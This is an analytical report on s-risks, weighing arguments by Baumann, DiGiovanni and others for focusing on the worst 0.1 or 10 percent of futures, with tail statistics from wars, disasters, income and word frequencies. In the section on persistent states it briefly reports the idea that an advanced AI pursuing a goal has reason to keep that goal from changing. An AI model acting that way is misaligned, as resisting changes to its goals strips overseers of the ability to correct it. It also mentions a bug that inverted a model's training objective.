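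Some people give extreme suffering *lexical* priority, meaning that no amount of mild suffering can be worse than it. A common objection is that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts long enough, so a series of small steps leads from torture to a mild discomfort that lasts long enough to be worse. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, replies that lexical priority could hold to a degree. It might be only 1 percent true between neighbouring intensities but completely true between states a hundred steps apart. Vinding also questions whether real numbers are the right way to represent badness. If they aren't, the tail share may have no meaning for badness, because calculating it requires adding up the badness of outcomes and dividing by the total.

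Giving extreme suffering lexical priority doesn't by itself imply prioritizing the worst outcomes. Many moderately bad futures also contain extreme suffering, so someone with a lexical view could rank futures by their amount of extreme suffering and would still need to know how that amount is distributed across them. Uncertainty also makes it harder to separate mild from extreme suffering. Vinding imagines a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10 percent chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger ones, each with a 51 percent chance. The small beings probably can't suffer that badly, but helping them covers about 200 times as many expected cases. Similarly, a future that seems to contain only mild suffering could contribute a lot of extreme suffering in expectation.

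Rozas objects to counting total suffering at all. In Rozas's example, beings spread throughout the universe and have wonderful lives, except for a very mild unpleasant sensation that lasts a few minutes. With enough beings, the total is astronomical, so this future would count as a serious s-risk. The definition in Baumann's book, which Knutsson quotes, avoids this by requiring "severe suffering". But the definition only determines whether the future is an s-risk, so a ranking by total suffering could still place it among the worst 0.1 percent unless the ranking gives mild sensations less weight or leaves them out.

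Rozas considers two alternatives, average well-being and the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but concedes that both also have unpalatable implications. Using averages would greatly weaken the case for focusing on the far tail, as the table shows, but it can also hide enormous numbers of victims. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so the unhappy beings would barely affect the average.

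## The argument for concentrating on the worst outcomes

Whichever measure of suffering people use, those who want to concentrate on the worst outcomes need a reason to think that this prevents more suffering than other work. Baumann and DiGiovanni both offer one, and both build on a comparison that Lukas Gloor made in 2018 between improving the worst futures and improving typical ones. Put together, their argument has four premises:

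1. Some possible futures contain vastly more suffering than a typical one.
2. Those futures are not so improbable that their low probability cancels out the extra suffering.
3. A fairly small set of factors leads to them, and people alive now can influence some of those factors.
4. Turning one of the worst futures into a median one prevents more suffering than turning a median future into one without suffering.

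The median future is the middle one in the ranking, with half of the probability on either side. DiGiovanni states the last two premises outright and treats the one about probability as implicit. (Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.)

### How much worse the worst futures could be

Baumann's best reason for focusing on the worst cases is that present suffering, though horrible, is very small compared with what could plausibly happen. DiGiovanni points out that, as far as anyone knows, no civilisation has yet settled space on a large scale or created minds that vastly outnumber the natural inhabitants of Earth-like planets. Baumann adds that the argument doesn't depend on space settlement, because even a civilisation that stays on Earth could contain vast numbers of beings who can suffer.

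If most futures do contain almost no suffering relative to the physical maximum, the worst ones could be many orders of magnitude worse than the rest. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann doubts that this makes future suffering unusual. The possible death toll of a war also spans many orders of magnitude, as does the harm done by crimes ranging from petty theft to murder. Police forces spend only part of their resources on the worst crimes, and Baumann finds it unclear whether those crimes do most of the harm. People can also imagine an earthquake that would kill half the population, but they do not organise disaster planning around one.

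The argument about the physical maximum leaves out probability, as the earthquake example shows. A future with a trillion times as much suffering as a typical one, but only a one-in-a-trillion chance, adds no more to expected suffering than a typical future that is certain. The maximum matters only if futures near it have a real chance of happening.

Baumann's examples are weaker as evidence about what people ought to do. Police budgets reflect politics and habit as well as harm, and Baumann observes that few people take expected-value reasoning seriously on moral questions. If so, we can't infer much about whether people should focus on extreme cases from the fact that they rarely do.

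### How improbable the worst futures are

The less probable the worst futures are, the worse they must be to justify concentrating on them. Suppose half of all futures are close to the median and a fraction p are far worse. One project would turn 1 percent of the worst futures into median ones, and another would turn 1 percent of the median futures into ones without suffering. The first project prevents more suffering if a worst future contains more than 1 + 0.5/p times as much suffering as a median one. That threshold is 6 times if p is 10 percent and 501 times if p is 0.1 percent.

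Baumann thinks that bad futures could be many orders of magnitude worse than anything seen so far, and finds it hard to argue that their probability is low enough to outweigh this. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very unlikely. Nobody has direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents would rather spend their resources on goals other than increasing suffering.

The second reason seems to count most against agential s-risks. Such a risk could arise, for example, if one powerful actor tried to extort something from another by threatening to create suffering, and then carried out the threat. Baumann thinks large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialise. He also warns against treating a specific story about how a catastrophe could unfold as strong evidence that it will, since people can tell such stories about a third world war too.

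One reply is that vast suffering can occur without anyone wanting it. DiGiovanni compares incidental s-risks to slavery. Corporal punishment aside, slaveholders generally didn't set out to cause suffering but accepted it because they gave their victims so little moral consideration. Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, suggests that creating huge numbers of artificial sentient beings, for example to experiment on them, could be very cheap and profitable.

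Another reply is that the few who do want suffering may be unusually powerful. DiGiovanni cites findings that sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a disposition to manipulate others). People who want to cause suffering may therefore be more inclined than most to seek power, and better at getting it. DiGiovanni also mentions accidents in which a system pursues the opposite of its intended goal. A bug at OpenAI once caused a language model to maximise outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them.

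The most general reply is that there are many independent paths to an s-risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives the example of discovering that digital minds are impossible, which would remove one group of scenarios but do nothing directly about industrial animal exploitation or authoritarian control. Agential, incidental and natural s-risks would also work through mechanisms familiar from history, though on a new scale. In a large enough population, a disaster that affected a tiny fraction of beings could still be astronomical.

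How much this reply achieves depends on whether the paths really are independent. Suppose there are a hundred paths, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, and each adds one unit of suffering if it occurs. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.5 percent. But many real paths share preconditions. Factory farming on other planets and the spread of wildlife to other planets both require space settlement, for instance. The table shows what happens if all hundred paths depend on a single condition, while each still has an overall probability of 0.1 percent:

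| What the paths depend on | Chance that at least one occurs | Share of expected suffering in the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 9.5% | 2% |
| A condition with a 10% chance | 6.3% | 4% |
| A condition with a 1% chance | 1.0% | 16% |
| A condition with a 0.1% chance | 0.1% | 100% |

Expected suffering is 0.1 units in every row, because a shared condition makes disasters rarer but also makes more of them happen together. The rows differ in how concentrated the suffering is. If the paths are independent, it is spread across almost a tenth of all futures, and the worst thousandth contains very little of it. The many-paths reply is therefore a good answer to the objection that s-risks are too improbable to matter, but the more independent the paths are, the more strongly it supports the 10 percent threshold over the 0.1 percent one.

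None of these replies gives a probability, and the Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that nobody can calculate a precise one. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, a reader asked Baumann (2020) for the most likely reason that s-risks might not be worth working on. He replied that they might turn out to be too unlikely, or too far in the future for anyone to influence now, though he didn't believe either at the time.

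People may also treat a good reason to prepare for a terrible future as evidence that one is coming, and so overestimate its probability. If the future is likely to go well, there is little suffering to prevent, so people who want to prevent suffering may do best to act as if it will go badly. Baumann (2020), in *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, calls such bets wagers and accepts them as grounds for a moderate change in priorities, but he stresses that a wager is different from an actual probability.

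### Whether a few factors lead to the worst futures

DiGiovanni illustrates the premise about a small set of factors with an analogy. If most mental illnesses had a single root cause, someone trying to improve mental health could concentrate on that cause. If they had no common cause, it might be better to choose among individual treatments for many different illnesses. Likewise, if future suffering has many unrelated causes, preventing any single event may not make a large difference.

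DiGiovanni and Baumann disagree about the main historical example, the rise of factory farming. DiGiovanni considers it plausible that this single development caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. The number of land animals slaughtered for meat each year rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020. Baumann doubts that factory farming is clearly the largest source of suffering today, given industrial fishing, insect farming and the animals that people harm incidentally. He concludes that present-day sources of suffering don't really support the hypothesis that extreme outcomes dominate.

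Both could be right, because a factor can lie behind many sources. Fishing, insect farming and factory farming are separate industries, but all three depend on people giving little weight to the suffering of animals. A change in that attitude could affect them all. Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, takes this approach to the future. Instead of predicting particular catastrophes, he lists conditions that make them more likely or more severe:

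- advanced technological capabilities
- a lack of effort to prevent the risks
- inadequate security and law enforcement
- polarisation and diverging values

He also worries about combinations of these conditions. Suppose three independent factors each have a 10 percent chance of going badly, so that all three go badly in 0.1 percent of futures. If each bad factor multiplies suffering by 10, that 0.1 percent accounts for 15 percent of expected suffering, while the worst 10 percent of futures account for 64 percent. If each bad factor multiplies suffering by 100, the shares are 77 and 99 percent. A small number of factors can therefore support either threshold, depending on how much each one increases suffering.

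The other half of the premise is that people alive now can influence these factors. Baumann notes that later decisions will probably change most of what we affect today, and that vast numbers of future decision-makers would dilute our influence. DiGiovanni adds that unpredictable events could stop a good influence from growing over time, or turn it into a bad one.

DiGiovanni's main answer involves *persistent states*, conditions that last for a very long time once the world enters them. If one such state is more prone to s-risks than another, and people now can make the safer one more likely, they only need to predict the effects of their actions up to the point where the world enters it. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI could create such a state, because a system that pursues a goal has reason to keep that goal from changing. An alternative is to leave future people better placed to prevent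 s-risks, since they will know more about them. DiGiovanni concedes that it may be very hard to tell which persistent states are dangerous. Baumann suggests the more modest aim of improving the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now, in the hope that the benefits last.

Both answers apply as much to moderately bad futures as to extreme ones. A civilisation could settle permanently into a state with ten times as much suffering as the median future, or a million times as much, and in either case the time to act would be before that happened.

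### Comparing the worst, median and suffering-free futures

Gloor's comparison combines the other premises. In the earlier example of ten equally likely futures, the median is 2.5 units of suffering and the worst future contains 60. Turning the worst future into a median one would prevent 57.5 units if that future came about. Turning an equally likely median future into one without suffering would prevent 2.5, so the first change is worth 23 times as much.

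Someone who rejects the comparison would put more effort into ending the kinds of suffering that already exist. DiGiovanni acknowledges, in favour of this, that present sources of suffering might persist into the distant future by default, and that we have much more direct evidence about them than about s-risks.

The first of DiGiovanni's two replies is that ordinary suffering may largely disappear without our help, as long as no s-risk occurs. Health and life satisfaction have improved over time, and people have extended moral concern to more kinds of beings. Cultivated meat, dairy and eggs may end the demand for animal products, and future civilisations may consist mainly of digital minds that their creators can design to be happy. Jonas Vollmer, who joined the discussion of Baumann's answers, likewise thought people generally expect the typical future to be much better than the present.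 If so, future people would solve the familiar problems anyway, but they could not reverse a persistent state that leads to an s-risk.

This reply depends on trends that may not continue. Baumann thinks it quite possible, but far from certain, that cultured meat will make factory farming obsolete within a century. DiGiovanni is unsure whether future civilisations would relieve the suffering of wild animals, on Earth or elsewhere, unless people start advocating for these animals soon.

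DiGiovanni's second reply is that even if ordinary suffering continued indefinitely, it would be small compared with the suffering in the worst futures, so preventing those futures would still matter more.

This argument works if ordinary suffering stays at roughly its present level, but it might grow with the population. If civilisation typically spread through space with its present attitudes to animals, the median future would contain an enormous amount of suffering. The gap between the worst futures and the median would shrink, and more of the expected suffering would lie in the middle of the distribution.

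Intuition is a poor guide to these comparisons. Baumann points to *proportion dominance*, the tendency to value helping 10 out of 10 victims more than helping 10 out of 100. It makes reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 seem more worthwhile than reducing it from 100 to 90, although both prevent the same amount. This bias discourages a focus on the worst cases. The illusion of control may encourage it, because people overestimate how much they can do about them.

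### Baumann's verdict

Baumann begins his overall assessment with how well a focus on the worst cases works in other areas. He considers the probability distributions that would support this focus "not particularly common, but also not unheard of". War is his best real-world example, and crime is less clear. He concludes that common sense moderately supports the focus in many areas, though people don't usually take it to extremes.

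He then finds no strong reason to treat future suffering differently. The huge range of possible futures has parallels elsewhere, and large-scale threats seem unlikely. We also know much less about the future than about wars or crimes, which could let extreme scenarios dominate or could just as easily bring the expected suffering of different world states closer together. He therefore stays close to his starting point and recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. This recommendation applies to world states rather than final totals.

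Baumann reached this conclusion before 2021, the date on the file of his essay. In January 2020, he was already connecting wagers to the question of whether extreme outcomes dominate. In an article dated 21 October 2020, he referred to his completed analysis and summarized its result as support for a "moderate, but not an exclusive focus" on worst-case scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *s-risks Archives* date Vinding's reply to 25 November 2020.

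Baumann reaches his verdict by weighing several considerations rather than deriving it from an estimated tail share, and he gives no figure for the "significant fraction". Uncertainty about whether the worst outcomes dominate doesn't by itself justify splitting resources, because someone maximising expected value would put everything into whichever option looks better on average. A split makes more sense if extra work on either option becomes less productive as more people work on it.

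### Which threshold the premises support

If the premises hold, they support focusing on some part of the tail rather than the median future, but they don't determine how far into the tail to look. Baumann says that a focus on s-risks requires only a class of scenarios that are plausible enough and significantly worse in expectation than, for example, wild animal suffering on Earth, and that these scenarios don't have to be very extreme. Many futures in the worst 10 percent could meet that description without being close to the worst 0.1 percent.

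Moving a fixed amount of probability to the median prevents more suffering the worse the future it comes from, so Gloor's comparison seems at first to favour focusing on the most extreme futures. But the same reasoning would favour the worst millionth of outcomes over the worst 0.1 percent, and finally the single worst future that anyone could affect. To avoid this, we have to consider how much probability there is to move, and which outcomes to prioritise then depends on the shape of the distribution.

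The next table shows this for lognormal distributions by comparing three efforts that succeed completely, however unrealistic that may be. The first reduces suffering in the worst 0.1 percent of futures to the median level, the second does the same for the rest of the worst 10 percent, and the third removes all suffering from the other 90 percent. Each figure is the reduction in expected suffering, as a multiple of the suffering in the median future.

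| Spread | Worst 0.1% becomes median | Rest of the worst 10% becomes median | No suffering in the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| σ = 2 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| σ = 3.5 | 301 | 150 | 6.1 |

In all three rows, the worst futures are far worse than the median, so moving a given amount of probability out of the tail does more good than moving the same amount out of the middle. But the group of futures that offers the largest total gain differs from row to row. With σ = 1, it is the milder 90 percent. With σ between about 1.4 and 3.0, it is the worst 10 percent excluding the worst 0.1 percent, a group that a person with a 0.1 percent threshold would ignore. The worst 0.1 percent offers the most only when σ is larger.

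## Evidence on how concentrated harm is

The future will happen only once, so nobody can measure how suffering is distributed across possible futures. Researchers have measured several past and present harms, however, and their results give a rough idea of which distributions are realistic. (Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.)

### Wars

Baumann thinks there is fairly strong evidence that war casualties are heavy-tailed, and finds it plausible but "not completely obvious" that people should focus on preventing the worst wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) has the longest record, with 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. It includes civilian deaths and a few mass killings by dictatorships. Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll up to the world population of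 2015 so that they could compare conflicts across the centuries. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, or 3 percent of humanity, while the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century killed about 19 percent.

Cirillo and Taleb then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which behaves like a Pareto distribution at its far end, to the conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths on this scale. They estimated its shape parameter, ξ, at 1.59. The tail index is the reciprocal of ξ, or 0.63. Without the population adjustment, ξ was 1.50 and the tail index 0.67. They also repeated the analysis 100,000 times, each time removing up to a tenth of these conflicts at random, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of the trials.

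A tail index below 1 implies an infinite average death toll. In a section of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo explains that the average only appears infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of deaths so that the world population, 7.2 billion, corresponded to infinity, fitted the distribution on the stretched scale and converted the result back. They estimated an average of 36.9 million deaths per conflict, about twice the average in the historical record. The historical average is lower because the largest wars that the fitted distribution allows have never happened.

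Even with a tail this heavy, the estimate implies that most expected deaths come from conflicts in the worst 10 percent but outside the worst 0.1 percent. The worst 10 percent account for more than 95 percent of the average of 36.9 million deaths, since the milder 90 percent contribute only about 1.4 million. The worst 0.1 percent would contribute at most 7.2 million, or about 20 percent, even if each of those conflicts killed all 7.2 billion people.

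Other records of war include much smaller conflicts, so a small fraction of wars can account for more of the deaths. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses the Correlates of War data, which cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and count only battle deaths. The median war killed 7,900 people, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) counts 40.2 million deaths in 662 wars of all kinds from the same project. The Second World War, 0.15 percent of those wars, therefore accounts for about 41 percent of the recorded deaths. Taleb and Douady showed that shares calculated directly from a record tend to be too low when the tail is heavy, but this share also depends on a single war, which is a very small sample.

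### Two exponents that are easy to confuse

Papers on wars use different numbers to describe the tail. Many report the exponent of the probability density, which describes how quickly wars of about a given size become less likely as that size increases. The tail index describes the same decline for wars of *at least* a given size, and it is always one lower than the density exponent. Clauset and colleagues report a density exponent of 1.53, so the tail index is 0.53. Cirillo and Taleb's ξ of 1.59 is close to that exponent, but ξ is the reciprocal of the tail index, which is therefore 0.63.

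Confusing the density exponent with the tail index can reverse a conclusion about whether to prioritise small or large wars. Under a Pareto distribution with tail index a, the expected deaths from wars that kill between d and 10d people are proportional to d^(1 − a). Suppose someone mistakes a density exponent of 1.6, which is typical for wars, for the tail index. Wars with 10 to 100 deaths then seem to cause 251 times as many expected deaths as wars with 100,000 to a million, since (10,000)^0.6 is 251. With the correct tail index of 0.6, the larger wars cause about 40 times as many expected deaths as the smaller ones.

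The mistake also hides most of the concentration in the far tail. With a tail index of 1.53, the worst 0.1 percent of wars would account for only 9 percent of deaths. With the correct index of 0.53, we have to assume some maximum death toll to get an answer at all, and the answer depends heavily on what we assume:

| Wars included | Largest possible war | Held by the worst 10% | Held by the worst 1% | Held by the worst 0.1% |
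|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7,061 deaths | 16.6 million deaths | 84% | 35% | 5% |
| Above 7,061 deaths | 8 billion deaths | 99% | 92% | 57% |
| Above 1,000 deaths | 8 billion deaths | 99.6% | 97% | 78% |

The first two rows start at wars with 7,061 deaths because Clauset and colleagues' estimate applies only above that size. The third row extends the same pattern down to 1,000 deaths, the usual minimum for a war in these data. In all three rows, the worst tenth of wars causes most of the deaths. The share caused by the worst thousandth differs between rows, mainly because of an assumption about wars larger than any in the record.

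### Whether the pattern continues beyond the largest known wars

In the second row, every war in the worst 0.1 percent would kill at least 1.3 billion people, almost 80 times as many as died in battle in the Second World War. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar extrapolation in *Only the Dead* (2019), estimating that a new war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people.

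One reason to doubt such figures is that battle deaths may not follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, who developed the standard method for testing power laws, found in 2009 that other distributions also fit the war data well. A lognormal can look similar over the observed range. Suppose the Second World War falls where the largest of 95 random draws typically would, about 2.45 standard deviations above the median on a log scale. Then σ, the standard deviation of the natural log of deaths, is 3.1, and the worst 0.1 percent of wars would account for about half of all deaths if there were no maximum. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single war.

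The power law could also stop holding somewhere between the largest war so far and a war that kills everyone. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts, because public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more people and because very large wars become too complex to manage. A war would also be unlikely to continue after killing 90 percent of the population. But nuclear and biological weapons may make it possible to kill everyone, which nineteenth-century armies could not do. The historical data can't show whether the power law holds for wars this large, because they contain none.

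A theory of how wars grow could help. Clauset and colleagues examined how battle deaths changed from one year of a conflict to the next between 1946 and 2008. Deaths were about as likely to increase by a factor of 10 or even 100 as to decrease by the same factor. In civil wars, however, fighting that killed more than about 500 people a year tended to become less intense, which helps explain why civil wars rarely reach the size of the largest wars between states. The researchers found no similar tendency in wars between states.

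In their model, each year's deaths are the previous year's multiplied by a random factor, much as Baumann treats future suffering as a product of many factors. But their factors have power-law tails, and wars between states last only about two years on average, so only a few factors are multiplied. The product therefore keeps a power-law tail instead of approaching a lognormal distribution. If even one of the factors that determine future suffering has such a tail, a lognormal would understate the share of suffering in the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes.

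The results also depend on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) examines individual attacks and clashes within wars and finds density exponents spread around 2.5, or a tail index of about 1.5. At that index, the worst 0.1 percent of events cause 10 percent of the deaths and the worst 10 percent cause 46 percent. Deaths are therefore much less concentrated among events within a war than among whole wars. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) also studies deaths per event, but it considers only power laws, a choice it justifies with a model in which groups of fighters merge and break apart. Its fit therefore doesn't show whether another distribution would describe the far tail better.

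### Natural disasters

Deaths from natural disasters appear to be about as concentrated as deaths from wars. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti analysed an international database of 16,295 disasters between 1900 and 2013, which together killed 38.5 million people. For disasters with more than 5,000 deaths, they estimated a density exponent of 1.48, so the tail index is 0.48. The index was 0.51 for earthquakes and 0.65 for storms. If the pattern for all disasters continued up to 8 billion deaths, the worst 10 percent of disasters above the 5,000 mark would account for 99 percent of expected deaths and the worst 0.1 percent for 52 percent.

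*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about disasters caused by extreme weather and climate. It also finds a heavy tail for deaths, heavier than for economic losses, but its estimates imply a finite average even without a maximum, which requires a tail index above 1. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's data also include earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. But the share of deaths from the worst 0.1 percent of disasters depends heavily on how far the index is above 1. That share is about five times as large at 1.1 as at 1.5.

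Deaths can be more concentrated than the physical events that cause them. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite a density exponent of about 2 for the energy released by earthquakes. This corresponds to a tail index of about 1, compared with 0.51 for earthquake deaths. One likely reason is that the death toll also depends on how many people live nearby and how well their buildings withstand shaking. The suffering in a future would similarly depend on how many beings there are and how others treat them, as well as on the available technology. Each additional source of variation can widen the distribution.

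How concentrated harm is also depends on the kind of harm measured. Economists who study collapses in consumption or output per person have found exponents of around 4, according to Chatterjee and Chakrabarti. This implies a much thinner tail than for deaths. Someone who used economic disasters as a model for future suffering would have little reason to focus on the worst 0.1 percent.

### Income, wealth and words

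The Center for Reducing Suffering's essay on fat-tailed distributions uses US income and wealth to show that these distributions don't always concentrate most of the total in a very small group. It reports that in 2019 the top 1 percent of earners received about 6 percent of all income, the top 7 percent received 25 percent, and the top 20 percent received roughly half. In 2007, the richest 1 percent of Americans held 35 percent of the wealth and the next 4 percent held 27 percent, while the poorest 60 percent held less than 5 percent.

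The essay doesn't give shares for the top 0.1 percent, but we can estimate them. A lognormal distribution with σ = 0.77 closely reproduces all three income figures, and one with σ = 1.94 reproduces the wealth figures. For the 135 words that make up half of the Brown Corpus, we can use Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank:

| What people measured | Held by the top 10% | Held by the top 1% | Held by the top 0.1% |
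|---|---|---|---|
| US income, 2019 | 31% | 6% | 1% |
| US wealth, 2007 | 74% | 35% | 12% |
| Words in the Brown Corpus | 80% | 60% | 39% |

Only the 6 and 35 percent figures come directly from the essay. The income figures probably understate inequality. The US Congressional Budget Office, which draws on tax records, puts the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income well above 10 percent.

The top 10 percent accounts for roughly three quarters of the total for both wealth and word frequencies, but the top 0.1 percent accounts for three times as large a share of word use as of wealth. If suffering were distributed across futures as wealth is across Americans, 88 percent of it would lie outside the worst 0.1 percent of futures. We can't tell from these examples which distribution the future follows, but they show that a distribution can be extremely unequal by everyday standards and still have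 most of its total outside the top 0.1 percent.

### Present-day sources of suffering

Records of wars and disasters count deaths, which are only a rough guide to suffering. Ideally we would measure how concentrated suffering itself is today, but the result depends on how we compare different animals and different kinds of harm.

Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimated in 2024 that fishers catch between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. The roughly 70 billion land animals that people kill for meat each year are 3 to 6 percent of the combined number. But most of these land animals are chickens, which live for about six weeks, or 1,000 hours, often in poor conditions throughout. If a caught fish suffers for one hour and we count hours instead of animals, land animals account for at least 97 percent of the total. This assumes that an hour is equally bad for a chicken and a fish, and nobody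 knows whether that is true.

The Smithsonian Institution estimates that about 10 quintillion insects are alive at any time, or millions for every fish caught in a year. Even a small chance that insects can suffer might therefore make them the largest source of suffering today, unless their suffering is very mild.

These uncertainties help explain why DiGiovanni and Baumann disagree about factory farming. If people can't agree on the largest source of suffering in a world they can observe, their estimates for future worlds will be even less reliable.

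### How likely s-risks are

Another approach is to ask people how probable s-risks are. Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability at 0.1 percent or more, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The Foundational Research Institute argued in its 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. People have estimated the probability of extinction more often. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among forecasters with strong track records and 3 percent among AI experts. If s-risks are a third as likely, their probability is between about 0.1 and 1 percent. These estimates cover only this century, but an s-risk could occur later. The forecasters also expected much slower progress in AI than has since occurred.

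The difference between 0.1 and 1 percent matters a great deal for the choice of threshold. Suppose every s-risk is equally bad and contains 1,000 times as much suffering as the average of all other futures:

| Probability of an s-risk | What the worst 0.1% contains | Held by all s-risks | Held by the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Every s-risk and some milder futures | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | Exactly the s-risks | 50% | 50% |
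| 1% | A tenth of the s-risks | 91% | 9% |
| 10% | A hundredth of the s-risks | 99% | 1% |

If s-risks have a probability of 1 percent rather than Baumann's minimum of 0.1 percent, s-risks account for a larger share of expected suffering, but the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes account for a smaller share. A higher probability estimate can therefore strengthen the case for working on s-risks while weakening the case for focusing on the worst 0.1 percent.

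The share of expected suffering that comes from s-risks also depends on how much suffering other futures contain. If s-risks had a probability of 0.1 percent and contained a million times as much suffering as the average of all other futures, they would account for 99.9 percent of expected suffering. But s-risks also differ in severity. If their probability were 1 percent, the worst tenth of them could still account for most expected suffering, provided they were far worse than the rest. A single probability for all s-risks doesn't show whether they are.

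### Why data cannot fix the far tail

Even if possible futures followed the same distribution as past wars, we would have too little data to measure the worst 0.1 percent. A sample of 95 wars has a 9 percent chance of including at least one from the worst 0.1 percent, and a sample of 565 conflicts has a 43 percent chance. We would need about 3,000 independent wars for a 95 percent chance, and one example would still be weak evidence of how bad such wars can get.

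Uncertainty about the spread of a lognormal distribution also changes the tail share itself, as uncertainty about the tail index does for a Pareto distribution. Suppose we think that future suffering is lognormal, with a known median, but that σ could be either 1 or 3. The next table gives the tail shares for different degrees of belief in σ = 3:

| Probability that σ is 3 rather than 1 | Held by the worst 10% | Held by the worst 0.1% |
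|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 2% |
| 1% | 60% | 34% |
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 97% | 54% |
| 100% | 96% | 46% |

If σ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes account for 54 percent of expected suffering, more than under either value alone. The average future is 1.6 times as bad as the median when σ is 1 and 90 times as bad when σ is 3, so almost all the expected suffering comes from the case where σ is 3. Almost all of the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes also come from that case. Because that case has only half the total probability, these outcomes are about the worst 0.2 percent within it, and they account for a larger share of its suffering than its worst 0.1 percent would.

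The effect is stronger when we think the wider spread is unlikely. A 10 percent chance that σ is 3 raises the worst 0.1 percent's share to 64 percent. Someone fairly confident that the distribution is narrow may therefore have more reason to look at the far tail than someone certain that it is wide. No one has nearly enough evidence to rule out a wide spread with near certainty.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have limited data on how much the planet will warm in response to greenhouse gases. Even if the possible values follow a bell curve, scientists have to estimate its spread from these data, and the true spread may be larger than it seems. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with much heavier tails, which shrink only as a power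 law.

Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. The harm from extreme warming then grows faster than its probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, an analyst must put some limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, and Weitzman argued that the answer may depend heavily on that limit, which is very hard to estimate. He didn't conclude that society should spend everything on preventing climate change.

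The same mathematics applies to future suffering. If the logarithm of suffering follows a bell curve and we must estimate the curve's spread from limited data, our uncertainty about the spread gives the logarithm a power-law tail. Because suffering grows exponentially with its logarithm, this tail makes expected suffering infinite, and the share that comes from the worst outcomes has no definite value. Suffering has a physical maximum, which makes the expected amount finite. But that maximum is so far above anything we have observed that the share in the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes could depend mostly on our estimate of it.

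William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to remove a minute chance of extinction, but people don't treat such risks that way. This objection is weaker against the argument about suffering, which makes no assumption about the value of consumption because uncertainty about the spread is enough to make the average infinite.

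Nordhaus also tested extreme cases in his own climate-economy model. He found that a catastrophe required a highly sensitive climate, very steep damages and no policy response, all at once. If people notice that warming is worse than they expected, they can reduce emissions before the worst happens. Some of the evidence on other harms fits this objection. Civil wars tend to become less intense once they grow large, and Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found that deaths from disasters had declined over the period they studied. But this kind of correction requires somebody who notices the suffering, wants to stop it and has enough power to do so, and many s-risk scenarios have no such person.

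## Whether a one-in-a-thousand outcome deserves full weight

How much the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes should count depends partly on how people ought to choose when they don't know what will happen. Anyone who minimises expected suffering gives each outcome a weight equal to its probability. Nothing special happens at 10 percent or at 0.1 percent, so both thresholds can only be rules of thumb for deciding where to look. People who reject expected value may give the worst outcomes extra weight, or none at all. (Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.)

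### Fanaticism and the cost of avoiding it

Expected value has no lower cut-off for probability, so a very unlikely outcome can outweigh everything else if it is bad enough. Philosophers call this *fanaticism* and often illustrate it with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) retells Nick Bostrom's version, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days if you hand over a small amount of money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that the promise is honest isn't zero, and if you say that chance is too small, the stranger can promise more days. A mugger could also threaten to cause suffering, so people who only want to prevent suffering face the same problem.

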